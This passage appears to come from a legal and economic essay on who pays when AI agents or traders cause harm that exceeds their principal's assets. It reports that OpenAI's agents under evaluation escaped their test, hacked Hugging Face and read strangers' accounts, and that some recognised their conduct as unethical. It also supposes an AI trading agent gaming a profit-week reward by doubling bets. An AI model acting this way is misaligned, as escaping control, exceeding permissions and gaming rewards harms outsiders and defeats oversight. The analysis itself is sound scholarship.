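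Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that present agency law has no adequate way to deal with developers, who have a lasting and largely hidden influence on what an AI agent does even while it is supposedly acting for its user. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" and is more concerned about them than about the objection many skeptics raise, that agency law presumes human agents. Lee would still adapt agency law rather than abandon it.

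How much an outsider recovers can depend more on the choice of defendant than on the legal theory. The wholesaler can collect at most $500,000 from the party-supply firm. If the developer shared the liability and had a few million dollars, the wholesaler could recover its full loss. Current agency law places liability mainly on the firm, which hired the agent but probably understands it least.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

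In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarizes the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account on another service. OpenAI (2026) had earlier counted four accounts on four outside services. The agents used two for the attack and only read the contents of the other two.

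These account holders were outsiders to the test. Hugging Face had worked with OpenAI before, but presumably had not charged it for the risk of a break-in.

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed its evaluations on July 7, two days before the attack began. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

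#### What OpenAI paid and offered

OpenAI used 3 million GPU hours to investigate the incident. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, values them at $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million as a safe guess, though OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. The company also slowed its research and delayed the release of a new model. All of this is agency cost, because it falls on OpenAI's owners.

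Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records so that researchers could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defenses. No court had ordered OpenAI to do either, and the $100 million was not an estimate of the damage, though The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* compared the request to an invoice.

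At the end of July, Novak (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that it was unclear whether OpenAI would ever agree. Delangue described their talks as "good conversations". OpenAI offered Hugging Face help with the investigation and a place in its trusted access program, which lets defenders use its models for security work. OpenAI did not mention any payment in its account.

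OpenAI could surely afford to compensate Hugging Face, but a victim that does not sue may recover nothing. Novak suspects that Delangue considers Hugging Face too small to fight a leading AI company in court.

#### The two lawsuits

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

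LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing someone else's computers without permission, so carelessness would not be enough for that claim. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The warnings of May and June matter because they bear on what people at the company knew.

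A California law in force since January 1, 2026 prevents OpenAI from using a defense like Air Canada's. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff still has to prove its case, and the defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

LASST also had to show its own injury to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as such an injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). LASST alleges that OpenAI engages in an unfair business practice by "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making."

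LASST wants an injunction and its lawyers' fees but no damages, so Hugging Face will receive no money even if LASST wins everything it has asked for. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on November 16. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" for knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Penalties would make OpenAI's owners bear more of the cost of such incidents, but the money would normally go to the government rather than to Hugging Face.

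OpenAI replied that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. In *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, Farrell (2026) writes that Bonta expects larger and more frequent attacks unless the company faces outside pressure. No ruling on the merits of either suit was known as of early December 2026.

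Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", though Bot Mutiny notes that it is unclear what the 80 are. The attack was not a loss of control in the narrow sense used here, because Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own servers and OpenAI later deactivated the research model that had done most of the hacking.

#### How the old rules would apply

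OpenAI developed and deployed the models and gave them their task, so Lee's problem of a developer hidden behind the user does not arise. Forlini notes that it is still legally unclear whether OpenAI's agents are entities in their own right or an extension of the company.

If the agents had been human employees, they would have lacked actual authority. According to LASST, a study by the research nonprofit METR found reasoning in which some agents recognized their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But vicarious liability does not require authority. OpenAI says its models were trying to solve the test it had set them, which is closer to a driver speeding to deliver on time than to one moving a friend's sofa. Two OpenAI employees stressed at a security conference that the company "did not intend" what the models did, but an employer's lack of intent would not protect it from vicarious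 liability.

All this depends on whether a court will treat software agents, about 700 of them in this case by LASST's count, as employees. A direct negligence claim avoids that difficulty, because a court can judge whether people at the company made careless decisions without settling what an AI agent is. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, lists several such decisions: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, how to respond when the agents coordinated to escape, and how soon to resume. Direct negligence therefore seems more promising for most people harmed by an AI agent, although it requires evidence that is usually inside the company. In this case, the public knows about the warnings largely because OpenAI published them.

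#### Anthropic's warning

Other companies face similar claims. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta found that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

Investors who read such a warning can offer less for a company's shares, but it does nothing to protect outsiders.

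### Harm that stays with the victims

Even when the law clearly makes a principal answerable for its agent, much of the harm may never reach the principal's accounts.

Causation is often impossible to prove for any one victim. Suppose the software that checks prescriptions has a fault that raises patients' risk of a heart problem from 3% to 5%. Of 100,000 patients, 5,000 develop the problem, and 2,000 of them would have stayed well without the fault. Each of the 5,000 can show only a 40% chance that the software was to blame. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so the software company might pay nothing for the 2,000 illnesses it caused.

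Some victims can prove that a company caused their injury but still lose because it owed them no duty of care. In 1977 a blackout left most of New York City without power, and Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. Another court had found the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. New York's highest court still rejected his claim in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), because his landlord, not Strauss, had the contract for lighting the stairs. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits. The same reasoning could protect the grid company from claims by many of the people its agent leaves without power.

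American courts also often reject claims for purely financial losses. The wholesaler's rotted roses are property damage, but the florists who had no roses to sell on Valentine's Day lost only profits and might recover nothing.

Contracts can block other claims, as CrowdStrike's liability cap threatened to block Delta's. A disclaimer does not bind a stranger who never agreed to it, but it can still affect who bears the loss. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer limits its liability to one year's fees, or $2,400. If the wholesaler sues the party-supply firm and collects $500,000, the firm can recover only $2,400 from the developer. The developer therefore loses almost nothing, even if the fault was in the model and the developer was best able to correct it.

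Finally, courts have no good way to value some harms. When OpenAI's models read two strangers' accounts and did nothing further with them, the account holders lost some privacy, but no invoice or repair bill shows how much. A court also cannot put a useful price on the end of a democracy, and no court would remain to award damages after human extinction.

Courts also don't usually award damages for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. If the grid company's agent creates a 1% chance of a national blackout each year, there will most likely be no blackout for decades, so nobody will have a claim for damages. Public nuisance law is a partial exception, because a judge can order a company to stop a dangerous activity before the worst happens. California is asking for such an order against OpenAI.

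## The judgment-proof problem: why limited assets weaken care

Suppose none of these obstacles exists. The grid company's agent causes a regional blackout, every household proves its loss, and a court orders the company to pay the full $1 billion. The company has only $100 million, so the households never receive the other $900 million. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it owes. The limit on what the company can pay also affects how much it spends beforehand on preventing a blackout.

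### How much care a firm will buy

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a firm in this position behaves. The firm can spend an amount x on care, meaning anything that makes an accident less likely, such as testing the agent before it touches the switches. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident happens, outsiders lose H.

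Society bears the cost of both the care and the accidents, so the best level of care is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)H

Under strict liability, a firm owes damages for the harm it causes, however careful it was. But it cannot pay more than its reachable assets, A. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that looks only at average costs, therefore minimizes

x + p(x) min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. Shavell used other letters, and this version is close to the one in Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*.

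Suppose the grid company faces a 2% chance of the $1 billion blackout if it does no testing, and every $3.5 million spent on testing halves that chance. With money in millions of dollars, p(x) = 0.02e^(−x/5) and H = 1,000.

The efficient amount of testing is $6.9 million, which cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%. At that point, one more dollar of testing prevents one dollar of expected harm (1 = 4e^(−x/5), so x = 5 ln 4). Testing and expected harm then total $11.9 million, compared with $20 million without testing.

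With assets of $100 million, the company will do no testing. The first dollar spent on testing would prevent $4 of expected harm but save the company only 40 cents. The chance of a blackout therefore stays at 2%, four times what it should be.

A company with $500 million in assets spends $3.5 million to halve the chance of harm once, then stops. The table compares firms of different sizes under strict liability and under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have.

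| Reachable assets (A) | Care under strict liability | Chance of blackout | Care under negligence | Chance of blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 2% | $0 | 2% |
| $300 million | $0.9 million | 1.7% | $0.9 million | 1.7% |
| $500 million | $3.5 million | 1% | $6.9 million | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | $6.9 million | 0.5% | $6.9 million | 0.5% |

A firm with too few assets also takes up activities it should avoid. Even with the best possible testing, letting the agent run the switches costs society $11.9 million, so it is worth doing only if the benefit exceeds that. The company with $100 million counts a cost of only $2 million, or 2% of its assets, and will go ahead for any benefit above $2 million. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

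### Why a negligence rule does better

Suppose courts set the standard of care at $6.9 million of testing. A company that meets it owes nothing even if the blackout happens. In the example, every company with more than about $368 million in assets will meet the standard, even if it could cause far more harm than it could pay for.

The $368 million is the amount of assets at which full care and carelessness cost a company the same. A careless company with that much does best to spend $1.9 million on testing and accept a 1.4% chance of losing everything, which costs another $5 million on average. The total is $6.9 million, which is also the cost of full care. A richer company has more to lose, so full care is its cheaper option.

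Spending the extra $5 million removes the same company's liability altogether under negligence, but under strict liability it only lowers the chance of having to pay from 1.4% to 0.5%, which gives the company a much weaker reason to spend it. Shavell proves more generally that, under negligence, firms start to take full care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might do.

The negligence rule has drawbacks, however. When a careful company causes a blackout, the households get nothing, whereas under strict liability they would at least collect its assets. A careful company also has no reason to ask whether it should be running the switches at all, however rich it is, because it never pays for the blackouts that care fails to prevent. The rule also works only if a court can tell how much testing is enough, which will be difficult while AI agents have no settled standard of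 care.

### Why firms turn down insurance

Liability insurance could let a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but the company may not want to buy it. Shavell gives the example of a person who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward the $70,000 they could not have paid anyway.

For the grid company with $100 million, a fair premium against a 2% chance of a $1 billion blackout is $20 million. Going without insurance costs it only $2 million on average.

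In Shavell's model, risk-neutral firms never insure against harm larger than their assets. Risk-averse people may, but only if they have enough wealth to protect. Under a negligence rule nobody buys insurance, because taking care is a cheaper way to avoid liability, though some might if they feared that a court would misjudge their care. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but an insured firm may take less care if its insurer cannot see how it behaves.

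### Care paid for with the victims' money

Shavell assumes that care does not use up the firm's assets. This holds for a driver who pays attention to the road, but not for a railroad that has to buy crossing gates. Miceli and Segerson discuss a 1990 article by Beard, who noticed that spending on care leaves less money for victims to collect. If the railroad has a 30% chance of an accident that would take everything it has left, a dollar spent on gates costs it only 70 cents on average. Beard showed that a firm with limited assets might even spend too much on care.

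The effect is tiny when accidents are rare. It raises the testing budget of the grid company with $500 million by only about $15,000. So although Beard's result is an exception to Shavell's, it offers little protection against catastrophes.

Miceli and Segerson also add lawyers' fees to the model, and these can protect a poor firm completely. They assume the firm pays its own lawyers before the victim receives anything. If a lawsuit over the rotted flowers would cost each side $300,000, the party-supply firm's $500,000 would shrink to $200,000, which is less than the wholesaler would spend to win it. So the wholesaler does not sue, and the firm has no financial reason to be careful.

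### Staying poor on purpose

Shavell takes a firm's assets as given, but owners can keep them out of victims' reach. Che and Spier call this "strategic judgment proofing". In the New York taxi trade, owners of large fleets divided them among many small companies with two or three medallions each, so that an accident put only the assets of the company that owned the cab at risk. One judge called the practice "a legalized racket". An injured pencil seller collected $10,000 of a $1 million award.

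Loans can protect assets too. Che and Spier's entrepreneur, who borrows $300 for a medallion and expects to earn $200, has a one in ten chance of causing the $1,000 accident. What she pays for the loan depends on who comes first afterwards:

- If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe, so the lender charges no interest (the example assumes that safe loans earn none). The victim gets the $200, and the entrepreneur makes $180 on average.
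- If the victim comes first, he gets both the medallion and the cash, $500 in all, and the lender gets nothing. To make up for this, the lender wants $333 back for every $300, and the entrepreneur makes only $150 on average.

The entrepreneur gains $30 by giving the lender first claim. The victims lose the same amount on average, since they miss out on a $300 medallion one time in ten.

Che and Spier nonetheless find that, for a loan of a given size, the entrepreneur takes more care when the lender has first claim. She pays less interest, so she has $200 to lose in an accident rather than $167. But she can borrow more than $300. She can borrow against everything the business will ever earn and pay the cash out to herself, which leaves victims nothing to collect.

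The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz objected that borrowing only exchanges one asset for another, because victims can collect the borrowed cash. Che and Spier agree that the cash has to leave the firm for borrowing to shield it from victims' claims. The firm can pay the cash out as dividends or higher salaries, or the owner can use it to buy a house that bankruptcy law lets them keep.

They propose letting lenders keep first claim up to a fixed limit and ranking any further lending behind the victims. In their model, this works better than always putting victims first or making lenders pay the damages the firm cannot. Both alternatives raise interest rates, which weakens care, and making lenders pay raises rates more.

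A large company can get a similar result with a subsidiary. Suppose a company with $5 billion runs the grid software itself under strict liability. It spends $6.9 million on testing and expects to pay an average of $5 million in damages, for a total of $11.9 million. It then moves the software into a subsidiary that has $100 million and does no testing. The parent now stands to lose only $2 million on average, so its owners are $9.9 million better off. Outsiders were fully compensated before the move, but now bear an average of $18 million in uncompensated losses.

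American courts sometimes make the parent pay anyway, for example when it has treated the subsidiary's bank account as its own. A parent that keeps careful books can usually avoid this liability.

### Making shareholders pay

In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed removing the reason for such arrangements. Shareholders would keep limited liability toward lenders and suppliers, who can charge for the risk. But if a company could not fully compensate the outsiders it had injured, its shareholders would have to pay the rest.

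Each shareholder would owe a part of the shortfall proportional to her stake. After the $1 billion blackout, a pension fund that owned 1% of the grid company would owe 1% of the missing $900 million, or $9 million. Nobody would have to cover anyone else's part, so shareholders would not need to keep track of one another's wealth, as Jensen and Meckling worried General Motors' shareholders would. Buyers would account for the possible bill, so the share price would fall as soon as the company took on a new danger, giving its managers a reason to avoid the danger before anyone was hurt.

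In the best-known reply, *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992), the securities lawyer Joseph Grundfest argued that the shares would move to investors who could not be made to pay damages. A share in a risky company might be worth $100 to such an investor and $90 to an American pension fund that would have to pay. An investment company in a country that ignores American judgments could buy the share from the fund for $95, and both would gain. If enough such buyers exist, the share price climbs back toward $100 and no longer discourages the company from creating the danger. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that capital markets do not make limited liability inevitable.

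Grundfest's objection is strong for companies whose shares trade every day, but much weaker when a parent company owns all of a subsidiary, because a court knows who the shareholder is and where to find its money. Making parents liable would also address thinly funded subsidiaries, which are probably the easiest way for a large company to become judgment-proof.

### Evidence from factories and oil wells

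Most of the evidence comes from pollution and other industrial hazards, where changes in the law have altered how much owners stand to lose.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for signs that companies had split off their dangerous work. They compared American industries by workers' exposure to hazards that may take years to cause disease. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins found a 20% increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980, and argued that large companies had shut down risky operations and bought the same work from small firms.

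This evidence is indirect, because the number of small firms can grow for many reasons and the study did not measure how careful they were. Che and Spier also cite a 2002 study by Brooks that found the opposite pattern in the oil industry. After liability for spills rose, oil companies did more of the work themselves, perhaps because they needed closer control to meet a higher standard of care.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company does not owe the cleanup costs of a subsidiary's site merely because it controls the subsidiary. The ruling gave parents new protection in parts of the country where courts had been stricter, and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions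 rose by 5% to 9% relative to the other plants. These subsidiaries had invested less in reducing pollution, as Shavell's model predicts, and had not increased production.

In the early 2000s, Texas began to require oil and gas producers to arrange financial cover for environmental damage, so that bankruptcy would no longer free them from the cost. Using state records, Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that about 6% of producers left the business immediately, and that these had poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average. Small producers also polluted less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

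The Texas study supports both parts of Shavell's argument, because small producers had been drilling too much and taking too little care. But leaking wells are more common and less costly than a national blackout. None of these studies shows how a company treats the risk of a disaster that has never happened and would cost many times what the company could pay.

### Agents that own nothing

An AI agent has no assets, which leaves it with even less than a taxi company whose only cab is mortgaged. Even if a court could order the agent itself to pay damages, victims would recover nothing and the order wouldn't deter anyone.

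Outsiders gain something when the agent is not a legal person. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), when an object such as a car or a dog causes harm, responsibility normally traces back to a person or company, which may have money to compensate the victim. If it traces back to nobody, lawyers call the harm an "act of god".

Some scholars want to make advanced AI systems legal persons. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two senses of legal personhood. Human beings are persons because of what they are, which the law only recognizes, while corporations are persons because the law creates them to arrange who is liable to whom.

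The corporate kind of personhood could easily be used to avoid liability. Suppose the owner of the party-supply firm could register her purchasing agent as a person and give it $1,000. When the flowers rotted, she could tell the wholesaler to sue the agent. She could do the same with a hundred copies of the agent, as the taxi owners did with their cabs, and registering each copy might cost her almost nothing.

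A legislature could prevent this by requiring each agent to hold enough money or by keeping the owner liable as well. Requiring the agent to hold money would give the wholesaler something to collect, but it would make the agent more careful only if the agent minded losing the money. Shavell's model works for a human taxi owner because she does mind.

Even without such a law, owners can already put an ordinary subsidiary in charge of an agent. Blaming the software is less likely to work. In an interview quoted in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella predicted that no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

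### Can the leading developers pay?

An October 2025 Lawfare article named the judgment-proof problem as one of three main reasons leading AI companies invest too little in safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested this by asking whether the companies could pay $20 billion, about the most that one company can insure against.

The largest companies could clearly pay a bill of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups mostly owned algorithms, reputation and the knowledge of their staff, who can leave for a competitor at any time because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. The assets that claimants can reach can therefore be a small fraction of what a start-up is worth. Trout thought a sudden bill of that size would probably bankrupt many start-ups, though OpenAI and Anthropic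 might be able to raise the money from investors.

Insurance would not have helped much. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude the failure of critical infrastructure and acts resembling war, and that they cap the payout on any one claim.

Trout expected limited assets to be the main problem and was surprised to conclude that they were not. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and puts more weight on competition between developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and the judgment-proof problem is the classic argument for compulsory insurance, so this conclusion does not obviously serve Trout's employer, though Trout goes on to defend compulsory insurance on other grounds.

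#### A $5 trillion disaster

An AI system could do more damage than the $20 billion that insurers will cover. In a passage quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts Anthropic's value at about $800 billion, up from about $60 billion in Trout's article, but a $5 trillion judgment would still leave the company deeply insolvent. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such harms if doing so is costly today.

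Baker replies that the incentive is large, though smaller than it should be, and tries to measure it. If the disaster has one chance in 10,000 of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society. Baker assumes that a company worth $800 billion would go bankrupt once it had to pay $400 billion, and therefore estimates that prevention is worth only $40 million to the company. This seems too low, because the owners of a bankrupt company lose everything it was worth. Here they would lose $800 billion, so prevention is worth $80 million to them.

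Prevention is worth $80 million to the owners, 16% of its value to society. How much this gap matters depends on how well safety spending works. In Baker's model, spending about $20 million reduces the risk tenfold, and the efficient amount to spend is $35 million. Owners with $800 billion to lose would spend about $19 million, which would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk but leave the disaster about six times as likely as it would be with efficient spending.

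Baker made up the numbers for illustration, and real safety research costs far more. But judging by them, "little incentive" is an exaggeration for a company this valuable. The phrase fits a start-up worth $1 billion much better, because its owners could lose only 0.02% of the $5 trillion.

Anthropic's market value is also a poor guide to how much the victims would receive. Much of it is expected profit, which, like the party-supply firm's hotel orders, no court could sell. After a $5 trillion disaster, customers would leave, governments might ban the company's models, and the shares could be worth almost nothing before the first case came to trial. The owners would then have lost $800 billion, but most of that value would have been destroyed rather than paid to the victims.

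#### Costs that managers put aside

Ball also gives a reason unrelated to insolvency. In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he writes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent very rare and extreme harms, because managers tend to put the costs of such harms out of their minds. If he is right, a company with $10 trillion might be careless too, and giving it more to lose would not help much. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), he argues that markets and liability often deal badly with catastrophic risks and that deliberate regulation is often necessary.

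The developer's wealth makes no difference in the worst disasters. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the legal system might stop working in such a disaster, and suggests punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Trout (2024) notes that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is to human existence.

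## Trading losses larger than the firm's capital

Banks and brokers let individual traders commit far more money than the firm owns. Official inquiries have traced several of the resulting losses in detail, so we can see who pays when an agent loses more than the firm's capital.

### Leverage and sold options

Suppose a trading firm has $100 million of capital and borrows $1,900 million to buy $2,000 million of shares. If the shares rise by 6%, the firm gains $120 million and more than doubles its capital. If they fall by 6%, it loses $120 million. The owners can lose only the firm's $100 million, so the lenders bear the other $20 million. If the firm had bought only $1,000 million of shares, the same fall would have cost it $60 million, and the lenders would have lost nothing.

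A trader can get the same effect without a loan by using futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. At first, the buyer pays only a deposit, called margin. If an exchange requires a deposit of 5% of the position's value, $100 million supports a position of $2 billion.

Selling options can be even more dangerous. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a trader sells an option to buy a share at $100 and collects $5 for it. If the share stays below $100, the holder doesn't use the option and the trader keeps the $5. If the share rises to $150, the trader must sell the holder a $150 share for $100, and loses $45 after counting the $5. At $300 the loss is $195, and it has no upper limit because the share price has none.

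The trader can also collect $5 for an option that lets its buyer sell the share at $100. Selling both options, which traders call a short straddle, makes money as long as the share ends between $90 and $110. It brings in steady income while markets are quiet but can lose many times that income after a shock.

### Why a losing trader bets more

A trader who loses $1 million on a coin toss can bet $2 million on the next one, then $4 million, doubling his bet until he wins. When he wins, he recovers his losses and is $1 million ahead. But seven losses in a row cost $127 million, which is $27 million more than the firm's capital.

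If the trader always stops after seven losses, he wins $1 million 127 times in 128 and loses $127 million once, so on average he gains nothing. The owners lose only $100 million of the $127 million, so they gain about $210,000 on average, and the firm's creditors lose the same amount.

The trader has a stronger reason to continue than the owners do. Suppose he has hidden a loss of $40 million and expects the firm to fire him if it finds out. He can bet another $40 million at even odds. If he wins, the loss disappears and he keeps his job. If he loses, the hidden loss grows to $80 million, but the penalty he expects is still losing his job.

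In *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek cite research showing that people take greater risks to escape losses than to secure gains. They add that doubling looks like skill at first because it produces a run of good returns before the disaster. An AI trading agent could adopt the same strategy without fearing for its job. If its developers rewarded it for the share of weeks that ended in profit, doubling would score very well.

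### Barings

Barings was a London bank more than 230 years old. In 1992 it put Nick Leeson in charge of its futures business in Singapore. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarizes what the official British inquiry found there.

Leeson had authority to buy contracts on the Singapore or Osaka exchange and sell matching ones on the other, to profit from small differences in price. The bank considered this low-risk because each purchase offset a sale. But he was betting on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and selling options, all without permission.

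Leeson put the bets in account number 88888. According to Brown and Steenbeek, he opened it, supposedly to hold small trading errors, two days after Barings joined the Singapore exchange. Within days he had the software changed so that reports on trading activity left the account out. He also supervised the staff who recorded the trades, so he could have them enter false ones. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003) describes how he also sold options and credited the fees to the account, where they covered up earlier losses.

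The hidden loss was more than £20 million at the end of 1993 and more than £200 million a year later. Doubling should make trading jump after prices fall but not after they rise, and Brown and Steenbeek looked for this pattern in exchange data. They concluded that someone, probably Leeson, had been doubling. Records of his last weeks support this, since they show that he added to his position when prices fell. The Kobe earthquake of January 1995 turned his options from an asset of about $178 million into a liability of about $108 million.

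By February 27, 1995, the loss had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million. Barings' recorded capital was about £350 million. A quarter of the loss came on a single day. Brown and Steenbeek write that if Barings had stopped Leeson at the end of January, the loss would have been about a quarter as large and the bank could probably have survived.

Managers in London could have stopped him by refusing to send money. According to Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the finance minister Kenneth Clarke said they generally believed they were lending it to clients. If so, they had lent more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, and nobody asked why the loans were so much larger. Brown and Steenbeek also mention Kane and DeTrask's suggestion that the managers may have known about the bets and let them grow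 as the only chance of saving the bank. Owners whose capital is already gone would gain from one more gamble. But the inquiry blamed confused management and failed controls, which could explain the same facts even if the managers didn't know about the bets.

#### Who paid for Barings

The Dutch bank ING bought most of the business for £660 million and promised to meet all obligations to creditors, customers and depositors, as The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* reported. The shareholders and bondholders of the parent company, Barings plc, did not benefit from the promise because ING did not buy that company.

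The bondholders, who included pension funds and a Catholic boarding school, had lent £275 million in three issues. The Independent's *Barings creditors to get limited payouts* reports that the liquidator proposed to repay one group in full with interest, another group 59%, and the holders of "perpetual" notes, which had the weakest claim, 24%. This implies that bondholders lost roughly £110 million of the money they had lent.

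Depositors, including the Queen and the Church of England, got their money back, according to The Spectator (1995). Clarke told Parliament that the government had used no public funds.

Barings Futures also sued its Singapore auditors, Deloitte & Touche. The High Court found them negligent but cut the damages by 50% to 80%, depending on the period, because Barings had managed its own business badly. The auditors owed nothing for losses after April 1994, when Barings was itself already financing the fraud.

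### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The agent that nearly bankrupted it was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that had once turned the old code on.

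The old code originally counted the shares it bought and stopped once it had filled an order. Knight moved that counter elsewhere in 2005 and never tested the old code again. As a result, when trading opened on August 1, 2012, the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion worth of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion worth that it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

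Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not normally read messages of that type. Once the trouble began, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse.

A broker must hold a minimum amount of liquid funds, known as net capital, and the SEC found that the loss caused Knight "significant net capital problems". Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a rival, Getco. A firm can run short of liquid funds without losing everything it is worth, and the investors are unlikely to have put money into Knight if they thought its business was worthless.

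### Société Générale

A trader's position can be worth more than the whole firm without ruining it. Between January 2 and January 18, 2008, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, bought €49 billion of futures on European share indexes. His desk's risk limit was €125 million. Reuters' *SocGen reels from record 7 billion U.S. dollar rogue trader fraud* put the bank's market value at about €36 billion.

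Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of its internal investigation, identifies 947 fictitious trades that hid Kerviel's bets by appearing to cancel them out. He also hid the €1.5 billion profit he made in 2007, because it would have revealed the size of his positions.

The bank discovered the €49 billion position on January 20 and sold it over the next three days, while markets were falling. The sale lost €6.4 billion, or 13% of the position. The hidden profit reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion, about a seventh of the bank's market value. A bank worth €3 billion would not have survived the same trades. Prices would have had to fall by nearly three-quarters for the position to lose as much as this bank was worth.

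The investigators found no sign that Kerviel had stolen anything. They thought he was hoping for a larger bonus, which could only have been a tiny fraction of what the bank lost. They also concluded that his superiors had not known the scale of his bets. Société Générale had an interest in that conclusion, though the investigators criticized the superiors for ignoring several warnings.

### AIG Financial Products

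AIG was once the world's largest insurance company. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on a loan or bond. The seller collects regular fees and must pay if the borrower defaults. Like sold options, the swaps earn the seller a modest income for years and can then cause a very large loss.

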